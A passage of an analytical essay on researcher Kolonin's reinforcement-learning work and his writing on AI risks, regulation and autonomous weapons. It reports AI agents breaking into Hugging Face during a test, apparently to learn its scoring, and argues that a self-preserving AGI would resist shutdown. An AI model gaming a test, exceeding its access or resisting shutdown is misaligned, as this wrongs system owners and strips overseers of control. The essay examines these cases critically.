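Suppose that on its first attempt the agent plays A and B correctly, then makes a bad third move, D, and loses a point. Global feedback lowers A, B and D to −1 each, so the agent will tend to avoid two good moves. Q-learning lowers only D, to −0.5. Beginners fail often, so global feedback can repeatedly penalize good openings for later mistakes. Kolonin and Vladimir Kryukov gave a similar explanation in 2025, writing that punishment for mistakes had suppressed the agent's exploration of new strategies.

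Like Kolonin, Monte Carlo methods, long standard in reinforcement learning, credit a whole sequence at once. They wait for the outcome and then update every step that led to it. They usually average the outcomes, whereas Kolonin's latest version adds them up. If only rewards count, a step that succeeds 50 times in 100 tries scores 50 and beats one that succeeds 10 times in 10, which scores 10. Subtracting failures would put the second step ahead, 10 to 0, but this is the negative feedback that stopped the ping-pong agent from learning.

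### The psyche as an operating system

Kolonin and Kryukov (spelled Krykov in the English version of their paper) built a broader theory around this agent. They describe the psyche as the operating system of a living or artificial agent, and intelligence as the part of it that makes decisions. At any moment the agent's state, *s*, consists of its needs, sensations and actions.

Each need has a long-term priority, *x*, which the English paper calls a "personality profile", and a current level of dissatisfaction, *y*. Motivation is *z = x · y*. Kolonin and Krykov call this a scalar product, but a scalar product is a single number and they want a list with one entry for each need, so the multiplication has to be need by need. The reward for a step is the total fall in dissatisfaction, weighted by priority:

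*r* = *x* · (*y* before − *y* after)

Suppose hunger has priority 2 and curiosity has priority 1. The agent eats, and its hunger falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but it gets bored and its curiosity rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The reward is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so eating was worthwhile.

The agent uses these rewards to learn a utility, *U*, for each move from one state to another, and estimates the move's probability, *P*, from how often it has happened. It then chooses the next state with the highest *U × P*. Taken literally, this formula is dangerous because it scores each outcome separately. If an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100, the gain scores 5, so the agent may choose the action even though it loses 45 on average. An agent meant to minimize threats to its existence would have to add up the scores of all an action's possible outcomes before choosing it.

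The learning formula also includes the agent's prediction error and energy use, but Kolonin and Krykov do not specify how to combine these with the reward.

The English version adds the two-system design and a memory with four layers: a long-term log of experience, a model learned from it, a short-term context and a focus of attention. The log is meant to keep new lessons from erasing old ones, since the agent can go back to the original evidence. This is a sensible answer to the problem of a model that stops learning after training, though the agent can also discard old or untrustworthy records to save space.

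To test the theory, they extended the ping-pong game to four needs: gaining rewards, avoiding punishments, novelty and predictability. They measured all four but varied the priorities of only the first two. The agent stored either whole sequences of states between rewards or maps of transitions from one state to the next. When rewards and punishments had equal priority, the agent learned more slowly, and with some models, boards and delays it couldn't learn at all. When rewards had priority, it learned in every condition. Kolonin had found the same thing in 2021. The paper gives no scores, and the result is only weak evidence for the theory of needs, because a simpler agent with one weight for rewards and another for punishments could have produced it too.

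### A larger test

In May 2026 Kolonin reported a more demanding experiment with Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The experiment ran for about six weeks on two laptops. A small hand-written program located the ball and paddle and gave the agent their horizontal positions. The agent used these to build a graph of the transitions it had experienced, so a person could trace any decision to earlier games.

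The agent could make good use of another player's experience. A hand-programmed player averaged 553 points out of a possible 864, and an agent working from the record of that player's games averaged 544. When the agent also learned as it played, it averaged 839 with rewards only and 787 with both rewards and punishments.

Learning from scratch was much less reliable. Kolonin tried 30 random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and the average score over 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30. He cites 31 for an expert human player. He then chose the best seed, the worst and one in between for longer runs. The better runs averaged 120 after 30 million frames and 196 after 41 million. Punishment did not prevent learning this time, and settings that included it did best when he compared options on his best seed.

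Kolonin concluded that for certain seeds his method learned at least as efficiently as DQN, the 2013 system that brought deep neural networks to Atari games. DQN averaged 168 points. Kolonin's paper gives DQN's training as 5.4 million frames in one place and 50 million in another. The original DQN paper gives 10 million, which could mean up to 40 million frames of play, because the program acted only on every fourth frame. Kolonin's best result is therefore at most roughly level with DQN's. DQN also worked from the screen image, and Kolonin acknowledges that his game-specific preparation may have given his agent an unfair advantage.

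He attributes his results to global feedback, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the prepared input. A fair test would give Q-learning the same ball and paddle positions and compare the two methods over many seeds. Searches found no independent test of global feedback or of the model of the psyche, and no published criticism of either. Even if global feedback clearly beat Q-learning at Breakout, that would not show that it could work in a hospital or a conversation, where nobody can reduce the situation to two positions.

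### Neural networks with proof checkers

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence for combining networks with logic. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. An AI model produced the proof, which also has a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In May of that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine of Paul Erdős's problems with proofs in Lean, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies now see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

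Because the checker verifies a formal proof, nobody has to trust the network that produced it. OpenAI released hundreds of results together, and only some had Lean versions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

But these systems divide the work differently from Kolonin's vertical design. The network does the creative reasoning, and the logical part only accepts or rejects the result. They also don't make the network's knowledge readable. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, compared the text to the writing of someone on psychedelics. Kolonin wants experts to read what a machine knows before they rely on it, whereas Lean lets them rely on a proof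 they cannot yet follow.

Lean can do this because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Before a similar checker could approve a medical decision, someone would have to define a correct decision just as exactly, and update the definition as medicine changed. Kolonin's readable rules and knowledge graphs could still be useful for writing and updating that definition.

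## The risks he warns of and the remedies he favours

In his reviews, Kolonin warns of many dangers from AI but never proposes that people stop trying to build general intelligence. In his 2018 review for the Russian International Affairs Council, he called its arrival a natural stage of evolution, like the formation of cells from molecules, and inevitable unless humanity perished first. He expected it to rescue humankind eventually, because he thought only non-biological life could outlast the Solar System and preserve "our civilization's information code". That code, however, could survive without any people. His outlook helps explain why he worries more about how people build and use AI than about whether they should.

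### Six threats and four remedies

The 2018 review lists six threats:

1. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. They don't need general intelligence, only a system that can process a lot of data quickly without an operator. His simplest example is a 3D-printed drone for contract killings.
2. A rival state may acquire weapons that react faster and predict better.
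3. Several states may then enter an arms race to make their weapons more intelligent, as Stanisław Lem had foreseen in his novel *Peace on Earth*.
4. A machine, even an industrial or household one, may set itself goals that conflict with people's, and its speed and foresight would help it to achieve them.
5. A minority may control automated production and exclude almost everyone else from it, which would widen inequality and leave fewer ways to rise in society.
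6. Global systems that spread information and make decisions may become so fast and so large that they cause social effects nobody can predict.

Kolonin thought people had not yet grasped how dangerous machines with their own goals could be. His example of an unpredictable global system was China's social credit system, which he called an experiment on the scale of a civilization. In practice it became a patchwork of blacklists and local schemes, many of them aimed at companies. A better example is the stock market, where on 6 May 2010 automated trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour.

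He proposed an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with measures to enforce it. He also wanted governments to fund research into explainable AI and into how machines set goals. He called for wider access to AI through open-source software and mass teaching of computing, paid for from AI profits. Finally, he wanted international rules on the openness of algorithms, so that international bodies, national agencies and private individuals could audit them.

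Some of these remedies fit the threats poorly. A treaty binds governments, but in Kolonin's Russian text the assassin's drone may come from a makeshift workshop. Mass teaching would help people shut out of production only if jobs remained to train for, and he suggested no other source of income. He also cited two of his own projects as examples, Aigents for personal agents that nobody can manipulate centrally and SingularityNET for openness, but gave no evidence that either had reduced any of the risks.

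### Values instead of rules

Kolonin hoped that research into goal-setting would change how people control machines. He wrote that people should program a system with values rather than rules, and control its targets rather than its actions.

He did not give an example, but a care robot can illustrate the point. Suppose the robot has a rule never to leave its patient's room. If the patient collapses in the corridor, it will stay where it is, whereas a robot that valued the patient's health would go out and help. The more adaptable a machine is, the more often it will face situations that the author of a rule did not foresee, so rules are a poor way to control general intelligence.

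In 2021 Kolonin called the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics useless in emergencies where any choice will harm somebody. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A self-driving car that must hit one of two people cannot obey that law, but it could still act on a value such as saving as many lives as possible.

Values also have a weakness, since a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. In the model of the psyche that Kolonin and Krykov later proposed, an agent's reward depends on the priorities of its needs, which work much like values. Suppose an agent gives a priority of 1 to finishing its task and 5 to keeping bystanders safe. A shortcut would reduce its dissatisfaction about the task by 0.6 and increase its dissatisfaction about safety by 0.1. The reward is 1 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the agent takes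 the shortcut. With a priority of 10 for safety, the reward would be −0.4 and the agent would refuse, but it would still take the shortcut if the gain on the task were big enough. A strict rule against endangering bystanders would apply regardless of the gain. A sensible designer would probably want values for unforeseen situations and a few fixed rules as well.

The same model is hard to reconcile with Kolonin's warning about machines that set their own goals. An AGI that minimizes danger to its own existence would have a reason to resist being switched off. In 2023 Kolonin had asked how much goal-setting people could safely delegate to AI, and within what limits, but left the question open. Designers could give self-preservation a low priority, but they would first have to agree on how low it should be.

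They would also have to agree on whose values to use. Kolonin wrote in 2021 that ethical intuitions differ significantly between cultures. Edmond Awad and colleagues found such differences in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), which collected about 40 million answers on whom a self-driving car should spare. People in many countries preferred to save the young over the old, for example, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Kolonin suggested that developers build the "core values" of each market into the knowledge graph of any system they sell there.

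He did not say who should choose those values. In the same review, he argued that states and corporations use AI to increase profits and keep ruling elites in power. If a government could define its country's core values, it could require every AI system on the market to favour the government.

### The dangers he added later

Kolonin's next review, written before the AGI conference of June 2020, dealt mainly with opaque neural networks. If a network fired a missile at a civilian plane, he wrote, people would need to find out why to prevent it from happening again. He also described a shoplifter in bright clothes whom a security system could not tell apart from shelves of equally colourful goods. A machine could make either mistake without having goals of its own.

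By 2021 he was more worried about who controlled AI. He saw the world's internet users as divided between the spheres of American companies, such as Google and Facebook, and Chinese ones, such as Baidu and Tencent. He expected these companies and their governments to manipulate people more as their AI became more powerful. He thought it symptomatic that OpenAI, which had started as an open project for the public, had closed its code and come to depend on Microsoft's money.

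ChatGPT raised Kolonin's opinion of what language models could do, but it also gave him new reasons for concern. In spring 2023 he predicted an unprecedented wave of fraud in which victims would get voice messages and video calls from fake relatives. In early 2024 criminals used a similar method on an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong, who sent them about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The theft shows that the method can work even on a company's staff, though a single case does not establish a wave.

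Kolonin also noted that people had expected robots to do the dirty work and leave art to humans, but AI was learning to write and draw while humans still changed tyres and cleaned stairwells. But he wrote in the same review that these tools were suitable only where mistakes didn't matter much or a user checked the output. By that reasoning, some creative workers would keep their jobs as critics, though an employer might need fewer of them.

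His broadest claim was that AI would "rob humans of their ability to think", as machines had already reduced the need for physical effort and memory. He pointed to operators of automated plants who lose the skill to run them by hand and cannot cope in an emergency. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found something similar among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In examinations done without AI, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths 28% of the time before they began using AI regularly and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Losing practice at one task is much less serious than losing the ability to think, and Kolonin believed that people could prevent that loss with deliberate mental exercise.

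In 2024 Kolonin also warned of the danger of relying on computers in another country. He was responding partly to *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the American government to secure dominance in AI and restrict other countries' ability to develop it. Kolonin's fear of losing access to foreign cloud services was realistic, since Microsoft had told Russian companies that March that it would suspend their access to many of its cloud products because of EU sanctions.

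### The AGI Russia poll on a ban

In March 2023, prominent scientists and business people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The AGI Russia community then held an anonymous poll on whether a ban on creating networks smarter than GPT-4 was necessary, and Kolonin published the results. The community's groups also discuss the social and existential issues of AI, according to *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*.

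| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No, AI needs no bans | 24% |
| No, a ban would be premature unless systems get even smarter | 9% |
| No, bans won't help | 30% |
| No, it is too late | 13% |
| Yes, because robots will kill us all | 4% |
| Yes, because otherwise we cannot rein in cybercrime and AI cyberwars | 8% |
| Yes, because robots will take all our jobs | 4% |
| Yes, so that AI develops only in countries that evade the ban while imposing it on others | 4% |
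| I am no judge | 19% |

The shares add up to 115%, so respondents could apparently choose several answers, and adding up the "no" answers would count some people twice. At most 20% chose any "yes" answer, and 19% said they were no judge, so about 61% or more must have chosen only "no" answers. Real support for a ban was probably below 20%, because the last "yes" answer reads like a sarcastic argument against a ban.

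Kolonin concluded from a poll that cyberthreats and military use were the main reasons for a possible ban, but that many more people opposed restrictions or thought them futile. The second conclusion is much better supported than the first, which depends on a lead of 8% to 4% in a poll with no stated sample size. Most opponents did not necessarily think AI was safe, since someone very worried about AI could also have chosen the most popular answer, that bans won't help.

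### Persuasion and digital attacks in 2026

Kolonin expected states, political campaigns and advertisers to mass-produce realistic text, sound and video, taking manipulation of the public to "a qualitatively new level". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) described two recent attempts. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently with local staff who did not know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so far that officials issued denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

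The comments came closest to the mass production that Kolonin had predicted, and they achieved the least. The operators did better when they used AI to support old methods such as forgery and front organizations. This suggests that he overestimated the effect of volume, although OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects among its own users, and more successful ones may have gone unnoticed.

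He also wrote in 2023 that language models operated only in digital space and posed "no obvious threat outside of it". He presumably meant physical danger, since the fraud he described in the same review would cost its victims real money. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored, as METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*.

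The break-in happened online, so it does not strictly contradict Kolonin. But his reassurance was too strong, because hospitals and power grids also depend on computers, and an agent that can enter one organization's systems without permission might be able to enter theirs.

The incident also counts against controlling agents' targets rather than their actions. Doing well on a test is a harmless target, and anyone who checked only the target would have missed the problem. Kolonin could reply that the agents lacked the right values, such as respect for other people's property. That may be true, but people would still have to watch what agents do to find out which values they have.

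### Open code and misuse

Kolonin's call for open-source AI conflicts with his fear of criminals and propagandists. A company can close a fraudster's account on its own service but cannot take back a model the fraudster has downloaded. Searches found no direct reply from him to this objection. But he argues in his reviews that closed systems leave a few corporations and states free to manipulate everyone else.

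Separating his remedies could avoid part of the conflict. Independent auditors could inspect a system's code and training without the developer publishing everything. This would spread access less than publication would, but it would make concealed manipulation harder. By Kolonin's own argument, publication alone would not be enough for an audit, because anyone can download an open neural network and still be unable to read what it has learned.

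### A weapons ban and Russia's need to catch up

At the end of his 2021 review, Kolonin called on Russia, the United States and China to work through the UN towards a complete ban on developing, deploying and using lethal autonomous weapons. He also urged Russia to catch up with the other two in neural networks, using its own software, computing equipment and data. A country could develop civilian AI and still renounce the weapons, but in practice the two aims are hard to separate. Dmitry Sheftelovich, writing in a 2018 booklet to which Kolonin also contributed, observed that governments can control the export of a cruise missile much more easily than the export of code, which has both civilian and military uses.

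A year later Kolonin thought that a ban was "almost impossible", at least until the war in Ukraine ended and countries radically revised the system of international security. Drones had already helped to decide the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and he expected the ability to work despite jamming to become a decisive advantage. Jamming the radio signal cuts a drone off from its operator, but a drone that chooses its own target can carry on. Under a ban, armies would have to give up this defence against jamming while they were fighting a war. Manufacturers, whose profits were rising sharply, also had a reason to resist.

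The 2022 review is also where Kolonin comes closest to addressing the tension between limiting weapons and catching up. He wrote that confrontation made the leading powers more dependent on a technological edge, and that AI could become more humane only after the international situation had stabilized. Meanwhile, he feared that Russia's lag would become irreversible without "extraordinary measures". He cited an almanac that ranked Russia between 17th and 22nd in the world for AI publications and patents.

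This explains why a government would not want to stop first, but not how the race would end. If each country tries to overtake the others while waiting for stability before it accepts limits, it helps prevent that stability. Kolonin had warned of such an arms race in 2018. In 2023 he justified catching up by appealing to "technological sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to run the technology it depends on without another country's permission. This is a good reason for Russia to have its own civilian AI. But he also expected smaller and more efficient models to make compact, intelligent weapons possible, so progress in civilian AI would also aid weapons development.

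The talks have gone much as he feared in 2022. Sheftelovich reported that they had produced no mutual commitments by early 2018, partly because countries could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. Some air-defence systems already fired without a human decision, because people reacted too slowly. In November 2026 Russia stalled a conference where governments were under pressure to start negotiating a binding treaty, and a dispute over observers' rights disrupted it, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Days later, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the final agreement. The countries agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.
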